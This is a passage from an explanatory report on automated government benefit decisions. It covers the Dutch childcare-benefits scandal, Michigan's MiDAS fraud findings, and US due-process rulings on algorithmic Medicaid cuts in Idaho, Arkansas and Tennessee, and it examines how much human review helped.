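A parent with a debt could normally ask for a personal payment plan, with monthly instalments based on what the household could afford. After two years the authority stopped collecting the remainder, although it could still deduct money from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. The authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from "intent or gross negligence", and the parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments.

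For the parent who owes €10,800, this means €450 a month. If the household could afford only €50 a month, it would have paid €1,200 over the two years under a personal plan. Parents who missed the larger instalments risked losing their car or having to sell their home, and in principle the authority could pursue them indefinitely. Debt-relief services could also turn them away because of the label.

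Between 2012 and 2019 the authority gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The government later examined a sample of the labels and judged 94 per cent unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded their reasons or explained them to the parents, so it does not measure how many parents had done nothing wrong. It does show that the authority rarely had a documented basis for a decision that could ruin a household.

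Internal notes from 2019 show that the authority used the label casually. The label had led officials to reject about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan, and in many cases no second official had reviewed the decision. Parents often received it because they had been late in reporting that the childcare had ended. It mostly affected people with the highest debts and lowest incomes, partly because the authority set a minimum debt for applying it.

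Accounts differ on whether some of these labels were automatic. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without checking, so that the authority could quickly deal with 7,000 requests for payment plans. Amnesty reports that the authority did this, but its source, the parliamentary report, records only that somebody proposed it and that what followed was still unknown.

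### What each inquiry examined

The 2020 committee had less than six months to find out what ministers and senior officials knew. It blamed all three branches of the state: parliament and the cabinet for making harsh laws, the tax authority for applying them en masse, and the administrative courts for neglecting their duty to protect individuals. The committee's remit excluded blacklists, risk profiles based on nationality, and the role of junior officials, so its report describes the model only briefly and relies on the data protection authority for the finding of discrimination.

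The data protection authority studied how the tax authority processed applicants' nationality. Amnesty used that work to argue that the model amounted to racial profiling, and added a human rights analysis and correspondence with the government. Amnesty called the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and did not claim that all the harm came from discrimination.

A second parliamentary inquiry examined several decades of fraud policy and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It concluded that the state had violated fundamental rights, checks and balances had not worked, and people had ignored the warnings, according to a speech on receiving the report published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2024). The inquiry also concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, according to an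 MP's question in Stultiens and Van Hijum (2024), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*. The all-or-nothing rule had been gone for more than four years by then, so the inquiry evidently thought the danger went beyond that rule.

### Did an algorithm do it?

Before the division adopted the algorithm in 2013, it had already chosen all-or-nothing recovery in 2009, won in court in 2012, and stopped benefits for groups of parents at suspect providers. These dates don't fit well with the common description of the scandal as a case of an algorithm ruining families.

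If the authority had never built the model, the CAF team would still have chosen its providers and the division would still have stopped payments to their customers. A parent with a €300 gap would still have owed €10,800, and an official could still have refused a payment plan. If the authority had kept the model but recovered money proportionately, flagged parents would have faced suspended payments and demands for documents, and foreign parents would have faced them more often. That is discrimination, and someone who went a few months without the benefit could lose a childcare place or a job. But the eventual debt would have been €270 instead of €10,800.

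These comparisons seem to support the view that law, court practice and human fraud hunting caused most of the financial damage, though the part about the law needs a correction. The statute had no provision for avoiding harsh outcomes, but officials had legal advice that they could be more lenient and decided against it.

The model still made things worse, to an extent that is hard to measure. It directed checks towards people without Dutch citizenship, and it learned from applications that the authority had classed as incorrect when officials were treating small defects as serious. If those classifications were unfair, the model would have picked out more people like the ones already treated unfairly. It remains uncertain how many families were harmed through the model and how many through group investigations. The committee did not investigate the profiles, while Amnesty concentrated on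 them, which partly explains why they give the model different weight.

### The officials who reviewed the cases

The computer approved the low-risk applications, and a civil servant examined the rest before the authority labelled anyone a fraudster. This check protected few families, because the conditions for meaningful review were missing.

The official lacked information because the system did not show the reasons for the score. Officials were also short of time, at least for payment plans, where someone had suggested labelling thousands of people without checking them to clear the backlog. After the Council of State's rulings, officials believed they had no authority to reduce a recovery, even when they thought it too harsh. A conscientious reviewer could have checked the example family's bank statements, correctly found the €300 gap and demanded €10,800. More careful checking would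 have found more such gaps.

The division also had a financial reason to find unjustified benefits. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra supervision, on condition that it earned the sum back every year by paying out less in such benefits. Its managers used that target to direct its work until 2019.

More people reviewed the cases of parents who objected. The division handled objections far too slowly and did not review them independently of the official who had made the first decision. Judges often ruled against the parents because the Council of State held that it did not have to test whether the recovery was proportionate. The legal coordinator and the Ombudsman recognised the injustice, but neither could order the division to pay anyone. Questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led the state secretary to accept in June 2019 that the CAF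 11 parents deserved compensation. He still let forced collection continue in the other CAF cases until parliament pressed him in November.

Many decisions to apply the "intent or gross negligence" label had no properly recorded reason. A second official might have stopped them if required to sign off on each label and told to reject any without such a reason. The authority would have had to accept a slower process and more rejected labels, when its managers wanted to get through the requests quickly.

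### Compensation in 2026

The cabinet responded to the committee in Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) and decided to pay victims a flat sum at short notice. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. More than 69,000 parents applied, and the recovery agency had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a state secretary's letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Those it recognised as victims had received €40,400 on average.

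About 60 per cent of recognised victims got exactly the €30,000 minimum after their full assessment, according to government answers published by the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). Given the average, this implies that the others received roughly €56,000 each. The government had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole recovery operation over several years. By March 2026 it had counted 14,805 parents who were recognised as victims in the full assessment after a quick initial check had missed them.

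Parents whose losses exceed these payments can claim additional damages, and the delays are now in these claims. The government aims to make an offer to every parent entitled to additional damages by the end of 2027. One route for claims is through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target. That minimum implies a backlog of about 10,000 claims, which SGH would clear around the middle of 2029 at its September pace.

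According to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), parents were waiting 180 days before SGH began to deal with their claims. The state secretary set up a task force to speed things up. In October she told parliament that slow handling of objections was also making the target harder to meet (Tweede Kamer, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026). That month the cabinet proposed a law to clarify the steps, deadlines and support that parents can expect from municipalities (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

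The scandal also harmed people who had never applied for the benefit, including claimants' children. Some children were taken into care, and *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reported in September that a promised re-examination of all their files would not go ahead for now. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, who had brought the case themselves. Eight days later, three MPs questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

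## The re-review of Michigan's automated fraud findings

Dutch families came to great harm even though officials handled many of their files, but the Dutch case does not show how they would have fared if a computer had decided alone. Michigan's unemployment agency has published figures that bear on this question. In 2016 and 2017 it re-examined nearly 63,000 fraud findings from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It overturned 85 per cent of the findings the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of those that had also gone to an investigator. The gap between these reversal rates may reflect the value of a human check, but it could also come from differences between the cases.

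### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS could take a fraud case from first suspicion to final demand without anyone reading it. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had laid off 400 full- and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, the year before the system launched.

The fullest description of the process is in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Five claimants had sued the system's contractors and the agency's managers. Judge David Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied logic trees, branching sets of fixed rules that the agency had supplied. When an employer's wage records did not fit the benefits someone had claimed, the system sent that person a questionnaire. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 by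 post. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.

Some of the questionnaire's multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant had also indicated that any false statement was unintentional. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. The agency's older questionnaire had included facts about the accusation and a warning that not responding would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one included neither.

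The system then issued three notices. Two had the same title and form number but different contents, and the third demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system added interest and intercepted federal and state tax refunds, and if these did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages. According to the same court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the name of the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by". Her name appeared even when no official had seen the claimant's file.

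Small differences in reported income could trigger a fraud finding. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, while her employer reported her actual earnings for each week. The figures did not match, and the state demanded $9,000 from her when she had collected $2,000 in benefits.

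The agency also averaged wages over a whole quarter, the same shortcut that produced false debts in Robodebt. For Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants in *Cahoo*, it recorded the same earnings, $733.45, and the same overpayment, $362, in each of the 13 weeks from early April to late June 2014. The overpayments came to $4,706, and the system added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

### Accusations that people did not see

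Many claimants had agreed to receive messages electronically, so the agency posted questionnaires and notices to their online accounts and sent a generic email asking them to log in. People who had found work and stopped claiming benefits had little reason to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead claimant, admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. The agency billed her for a $7,095 overpayment and a $28,380 penalty.

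Some letters also failed to reach claimants. In October 2014 the agency mailed a questionnaire to Michelle Davison at an address in Flint, and the notice that followed came back undeliverable. She phoned the agency in December with her new address. It never resent the questionnaire, but in January it issued another fraud finding. Davison said she learned of the accusation only when the government took her tax refund. The judge noted that her memory of the dates was poor, but she won a late appeal in 2017.

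A lawyer for the state confirmed in court that the agency had used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. In *Automated Stategraft*, the law professor Rachael Kohl, who represented some of the claimants, writes that the agency sent these findings to out-of-date addresses and treated them as final after 30 days, even if the claimant had never received them. She recalls a disabled veteran who had collected $8,946 in benefits and faced a bill of more than $50,000.

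Michigan's auditor general published two audits of the state's unemployment agency in 2016. The February audit showed that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The April audit found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17 reports that the auditor also wanted the agency to gather more information before it found fraud.

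Meanwhile, the fund that held the state's income from penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

Moffet-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a federal judge halted collection on the findings until staff had reviewed and affirmed each one, and the governor signed a ban on fraud findings made without human involvement.

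### What the agency reversed

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017) gives the final results. The agency had reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The reversal rates exclude another 4,955 cases that it had settled through appeals. All the cases together involved 49,910 people. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

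| Group | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-only cases, first batch (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Staff-involved cases, interim count (May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Computer-only cases, final count (August 2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Cases referred to an investigator, final count (August 2017) | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
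| All unappealed cases (August 2017) | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The best-known figure, 93 per cent, is the share of cases in the first batch in which the agency found no fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency had re-reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The computer had decided these cases alone, according to an Associated Press report of January 2017. The agency had not yet finished with the cases that also involved staff, whose review it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

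The 93 and 85 per cent figures are therefore compatible. If the first batch belongs to the 40,195 computer-only cases and its results did not change, the agency reversed about 13,200 of the other 17,768, or 74 per cent, which brings the rate for the whole group down to 85 per cent. In May 2017, though, the agency had counted more than 20,000 computer-only cases and roughly 28,000 with some staff involvement. By August the computer-only group had almost doubled and the other had shrunk by more than 5,000. The agency did not explain the change, but it may have moved cases between the groups.

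Kohl applies the 93 per cent to all of the 60,000-plus findings, which would mean over 58,000 false accusations, about 14,000 more than the agency reversed. The common claim that MiDAS falsely accused 40,000 people is also doubtful, because in early 2017 the agency used that number for everyone whose case was under review. The agency has not published how many people had a finding reversed, but if reversals were spread evenly, the number would be about 32,000.

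Another statistic, that only 8 per cent of fraud findings survived, concerns people who appealed. According to The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*, the agency withdrew roughly 8,500 fraud cases from the appeal system, reviewed most of them and affirmed 8 per cent. Michigan Public (2016) attributes the figure to the state auditor and describes it as the share upheld on appeal. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about people who never appealed, because those who did may have had stronger cases.

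### What a reversal meant

Reversing a fraud finding did not necessarily clear the debt or mean that the system had been wrong about the overpayment. According to the agency, most of these claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. If a reviewer reversed only the fraud finding in a case with Cahoo's figures, the $28,380 penalty would disappear, but the claimant could still owe the $7,095 overpayment.

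The agency gave detailed reasons only for the staff-involved cases, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), its interim report from May. Of the 6,872 reversals:

- 72 per cent were cases in which the agency had averaged wages over a quarter
- 15 per cent followed new information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant
- 7.5 per cent turned on information that had reached the agency after the original decision and was already on file
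- 5 per cent involved no overpayment at all
- 0.5 per cent were cases that the state's hearing office had sent back

The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging as proof that someone worked in a particular week. Reviewers therefore reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, though nobody knows how many. In their cases, the reversal shows only that the agency lacked proof.

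Averaging also makes it hard to accept the agency's statement that most people had been overpaid. If the agency calculated an overpayment from a quarterly average, it cannot know that the overpayment happened. The statement may still be true of the computer-only cases, which made up more than three-quarters of all reversals, but the agency did not publish a breakdown for them.

In the staff-involved cases, at least, the main fault was a rule that both employees and the computer applied, which limits what human sign-off could have prevented. An official who had contacted the claimants before deciding might, however, have got the 15 per cent right the first time.

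Only 13 per cent of the reversals in the interim count led to a refund, because the agency had often collected none of the penalty. Even an unpaid debt can harm a claimant. Cahoo discovered the full amount on her credit report and filed for bankruptcy in 2016. The news service Gongwer mentions 1,100 people who went bankrupt, though it is unclear how many would have done so without the debt.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

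The agency did not assign cases at random to the computer or to investigators, and it has not published its criteria for referring them. It said that the cases involving staff had included contact with the claimant, whereas a computer-only finding could be based only on a missing answer from the claimant. Such findings would be easier to overturn even if the investigators had not improved the decisions.

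If investigators had approved every accusation they received, they would have protected nobody. An accurate re-review would still have produced exactly the published rates if 56 per cent of the claimants in their cases had committed fraud, compared with 15 per cent in the computer-only group.

Very good investigators could also produce these rates. The 62,784 cases include only those that ended in a fraud penalty, so they leave out anyone an investigator cleared at the time. Suppose both groups started with 15 real frauds in every 100 accusations. If investigators cleared 73 of the 85 innocent people and none of the 15 guilty, 27 fraud findings would remain. Twelve of those would be wrong, a reversal rate of 44 per cent.

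The groups were also hard to tell apart. In the case files, the word "batch" marked steps that the system had taken automatically. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants. But "batch" appeared beside each stage of the decisions, which took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An employee typed in answers that Hyon Pak had given on paper two years earlier and opened the files, and the system decided them about four hours later. Davison's file had employees' names beside almost every step, yet nobody re-sent the questionnaire. Staff who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees as the system, so a claimant's silence led to the same result.

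The agency was also reviewing its own work and could have been biased toward either upholding or reversing its findings. Every reversal risked a refund and more embarrassment, but the agency was under pressure from a member of Congress, the Department of Labor and a federal lawsuit to correct its mistakes. State House Democrats complained of "little transparency" in the process, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). An outside panel could have re-decided a random sample from each group without knowing which group each case came from, but the agency reported no such test.

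The figures are still good evidence that human involvement did not make the findings reliable. Investigators had a part in about 9,900 fraud findings that their agency later withdrew, though it is unknown how many others they prevented.

### Bauserman and the people it left out

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund before looking at his evidence. In September it accepted that he had been eligible all along, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

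Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency that year. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants had to file within six months of the agency first taking their property. The ruling ended the claims of the people the agency had pursued soonest after the system's launch, including Karl Williams, one of the three, and everyone else whose property it had first taken before 9 March 2015.

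The agency also argued that the state's unemployment law already gave claimants a remedy. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices disagreed in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) and held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test for when courts can award damages, and thought this case did not meet it.

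The state settled for $20 million that October. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), claimants could share in the settlement only if the computer had issued the original fraud finding and the agency had first collected money from them on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded people whose finding came from an employee, even one who had applied the same rules, and people who were harmed by the debt but never paid any of it. Mendyk would not have qualified, because the agency began taking her money in May 2014.

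About 3,200 people joined, according to Bridge Michigan's report on the final approval in January 2024. They amounted to about 6 per cent of the number the agency had accused, and their average share was $6,250 before lawyers' fees. The claimants' lawyer said they would all get back more than they had lost, and those who had gone through a traumatic event because of the accusation would get substantial extra payments.

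An earlier federal case, *Zynda*, covered more people but was mainly about procedure. The agency's summary of that settlement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), describes the re-review, notices by post as well as email, wage records that can be matched to particular weeks, and a pause in collection during appeals, but doesn't mention damages. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some people who had missed the 30-day deadline.

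### The suits against the contractors

The five claimants in *Cahoo* tried to hold private companies responsible. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS from its own commercial software, and CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project. Both companies argued that the agency had made the decisions and that officials had handled most of the five cases. Lawson answered that the claimants' injury was losing property without proper notice or a hearing, which could happen whether or not an employee had taken part.

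The evidence against CSG was mixed. CSG had recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better figures, and had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". But it had also proposed clearer questionnaires, which the agency did not adopt, and wanted an examiner to review the system's recommended decisions. An examiner who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree.

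FAST had less influence over policy. It argued that it had followed the state's instructions in good faith, but Lawson rejected that defence. In 2021 he dismissed Pak's claim but let the other four pursue their claims against both companies. He also refused to dismiss the claims against Moffet-Massey and another senior official, Stephen Geskey. Geskey testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded".

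The officials fared better on appeal in June 2023, when a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not face a jury, according to *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023). The claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Officials are immune from paying damages unless claimants show this.

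## What the law requires before a benefit is cut

The basic American rule about stopping benefits is much older than MiDAS, although the claimants in *Cahoo* could not show that Michigan's officials had violated clearly established law. The Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process, which means notice and a fair chance to be heard. Courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as property. Whether the hearing must come before the payments stop depends largely on whether paying the arrears later would repair the damage.

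### Goldberg and the means to live

In the late 1960s, New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. The city then adopted a procedure that could involve three officials. A caseworker with doubts about someone's eligibility had to discuss them with the claimant before recommending that payments stop. If a supervisor agreed, the claimant received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped. The claimant could still have a full hearing afterwards, and would receive all the withheld money if they won.

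In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was unconstitutional to stop welfare payments when claimants could not first appear before the official who made the final decision. Claimants could send a written statement, but many lacked the education to write an effective one. Their caseworkers could speak for them, but had usually gathered the facts against them. If the agency stopped the payments by mistake, an eligible person might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and would find it hard to challenge the agency while looking for money for food and rent.

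The Court therefore required a hearing before payments stop. Claimants must receive the reasons in time to respond, and may speak, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The person deciding must be impartial and must not have taken part in the original decision. They must also give reasons based on the evidence presented at the hearing.

*Goldberg* bears directly on the value of human sign-off, although the case did not involve computers. A termination in New York could have had three officials' approval, and the Court still found the process inadequate because the claimant could not appear in person. It gave claimants the right to a hearing where they could contest the decision themselves before losing their benefits.

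Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it had good reason to think ineligible, and could rarely get the money back. He also predicted that agencies would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them anything. The majority accepted that the state would probably not recover the money, but considered wrongful termination the greater danger.

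### Mathews and back pay

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968. In 1972 he wrote in a state agency questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, told him it had tentatively found that he was no longer disabled, and let him reply in writing. It then ended his benefits, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first, according to FindLaw's copy of the case.

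In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. It set out three factors that courts still weigh when they decide how much process an agency owes:

- what the claimant stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much another safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

The Court reasoned that Eldridge would lose only the use of the money while he waited, because he would receive full back pay if he eventually won. New York's welfare claimants were also entitled to full back pay, but welfare went only to people without other means, while disability insurance did not depend on need. A disabled worker might have savings or a working spouse, or could apply for welfare. The Court thought most could survive the wait, even though it lasted more than a year.

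The Court also expected fewer mistakes, since these decisions relied mainly on written medical reports. The two sides disagreed about the error rate. One figure, 58.6 per cent, was the reversal rate among people who had lost at reconsideration and appealed again. The other, 3.3 per cent, was the share of all denials that were reversed, leaving out mistakes the agency had corrected on reconsideration. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. The same difficulty arose with Michigan's reversal rates.

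Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that while Eldridge waited, the lender had foreclosed on the family's home, their furniture had been repossessed, and Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay could replace the missing cheques but would not necessarily bring back the house. The majority considered the typical claimant and gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who had designed the procedure. This made it easier for agencies to defend a process that looked careful as written.

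### What a hearing costs

The Court did not put numbers on its three factors, but a simple example shows how they interact. Suppose an agency proposes 1,000 terminations, of which 200 are wrong. Holding a hearing in every case would cost $200 per hearing and reduce the number of wrongful terminations to 50.

- wrongful terminations without hearings: 200
- wrongful terminations with hearings: 50
- wrongful terminations avoided: 150
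- cost of the hearings: 1,000 × $200 = $200,000
- cost of each wrongful termination avoided: $200,000 ÷ 150 = about $1,333

On these figures, the hearings are worthwhile if a wrongful termination causes more than $1,333 of harm on average. Someone who loses $300 a month for four months loses $1,200. If that money is later repaid and the only remaining harm is inconvenience, the hearings look expensive and a later appeal may be enough. If the missing rent leads to an eviction, the harm could easily exceed $1,333, and repaying the $1,200 would not undo the eviction.

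The calculation leaves out the cost that most worried Black. If the 800 people who were ineligible received $300 a month for two more months while they waited for their hearings, the agency would pay out another $480,000. Unless it recovered some of that money, each wrongful termination avoided would then cost about $4,533.

The result also depends heavily on how often the original decisions are wrong. If 85 per cent of terminations were wrong, matching Michigan's reversal rate for computer-only fraud findings, and hearings cut that to 5 per cent, each mistake avoided would cost only $250 in hearings. An agency that doesn't test its software therefore cannot know whether hearings are worth their cost.

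### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. An assessor visits each person and records their needs on a form, and a software tool turns the entries into an annual budget. For one claimant, the tool started with a standard $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments.

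In 2011 Idaho sent notices of lower budgets that did not explain the reductions. It said the formula was a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants. A court stopped the cuts, and a federal appeals court upheld a wider injunction protecting everyone in the programme from reductions without proper notice, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

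The main ruling on the software was *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The state had started with 3,512 participants' records but built the tool from only 733, because so many of the others contained errors or gaps. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The state knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, which itself violated due process.

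Idaho once had a step in which a person reconsidered the tool's figure, and 62 per cent of the budgets reviewed went up. The state then abolished this step. The state itself estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, so the reviewed cases were probably not typical. Even so, this is better evidence for human review than Michigan's figures, because Idaho's reviewers changed what the computer had produced.

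A programme manager still reviewed each appeal, but could raise a budget only if the claimant's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined that phrase, and the manager relied on her own judgement. Claimants who lost did not learn why. Some 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked the manager how the state ensured that such people could appeal if nobody volunteered to help, she said she was not aware of the state doing anything.

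The judge applied *Mathews* and gave the state 90 days to produce plans for testing and improving the tool, defining "health and safety" in writing, and letting claimants use the assessor's scoring booklet in their appeals. The booklet's publisher had objected on copyright grounds, but a few points in the scoring could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state also had to get a competent person to commit to helping each claimant before it could confirm a reduction, which is an unusually practical protection for someone who cannot read the notice.

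The parties settled later that year, but according to the ACLU of Idaho, the state has yet to introduce a fair replacement. In 2023 Idaho asked permission to withhold the manual for a possible new assessment tool from claimants, as its publisher wanted, but a magistrate judge refused, according to a press release by the ACLU of Idaho (2023). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up work on the replacement.

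### Arkansas and the nurses' discretion

For about 17 years, nurses employed by Arkansas decided how many hours of home care each disabled person in a Medicaid programme should receive. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm. Nurses now asked 286 questions, and the software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. Nurses could not change a tier they thought was wrong.

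Seven claimants sued after losing 43 per cent of their hours on average. They acknowledged that the state's figures showed cuts for 47 per cent of people in the programme and increases for 43 per cent, but argued that the change had hit the most severely disabled hardest.

One of the seven, Louella Jones, has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis. Her care was cut from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin was irritated. The others described similar problems in sworn statements. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court agreed that the harm was irreparable, meaning that money could not adequately compensate for it. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reassessing the seven with the algorithm. According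 to Justia's summary of the case, the claimants also did not have to complete the agency's own appeals before going to court.

The claimants won because Arkansas had not properly announced the change. State law required public notice of new rules, but the agency's notice did not explain the switch to an algorithm, and a letter told people they would keep receiving the same services. The courts did not decide whether due process required a nurse's judgement, and the agency could try to correct the defect by issuing a proper notice.

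In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted the rule. The agency issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, and the judge held the agency in contempt. The state supreme court overturned the contempt finding five to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) explains that the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of the judge's order.

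Arkansas could not go back to having nurses set the hours. The federal Medicaid agency told the state that subjective methods such as professional discretion were unacceptable and that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Nurses might well have given similar people different hours, which a formula avoids. But under this instruction, a nurse could have signed every decision without being allowed to change any of them.

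After 2018, Arkansas replaced the algorithm with a simpler one that classed 30 per cent of the people in the programme as entirely ineligible. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' advocates, the state cut off many of these people immediately, before they could appeal, although the advocates had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

### Tennessee's missing categories

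Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers people in dozens of eligibility categories. Someone who no longer qualifies in one may still qualify in another, so the law requires the state to check all of them before ending a person's coverage. In 2019 the state introduced software that could make these decisions without human intervention. For several months the software did not consistently load the data that identified people in certain disability-related categories, and it wrongly found some of them ineligible.

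Until 2020, staff were supposed to look up some of the missing information by hand, but they did not always do so. Similar mistakes continued for years. In 2023 an employee could not find one disabled man's category in the usual place and warned him that his coverage would soon end, although he still qualified. The employee should have looked elsewhere in his records.

The software also merged DiJuana Davis's records with another family's, because both had the same case number in an older system. TennCare sent requests for information to the wrong address, received no answer and ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She found out when she called, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

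In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found after a trial that there were violations of the Medicaid Act, due process and disability law. The National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024), written by lawyers for the claimants, groups the violations under notices, hearings and screening for disability-related coverage.

Every notice said that TennCare had considered the person for different kinds of coverage, which was misleading because the software had skipped some. More than 179,000 people received a notice that cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the rule that applied to them. These notices included a legal reason but gave recipients almost nothing to argue against. A senior official admitted knowing that federal law required a specific citation, but said that other changes to the system were more urgent.

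TennCare also refused hearings to people who did not identify a factual mistake it accepted as valid. Someone whose notice says only that they do not qualify can hardly know which fact the software got wrong. Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that this policy unlawfully denied people hearings. He also wrote that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors that had cut off disabled people, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*.

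The claimants lost on some issues. They asked the court to restore coverage until TennCare could reassess people lawfully and, unlike the claimants in *Bauserman*, did not seek damages. Crenshaw postponed a decision on an injunction while the two sides went to mediation (Fierce Healthcare, *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules*).

### Missouri's unanswered calls

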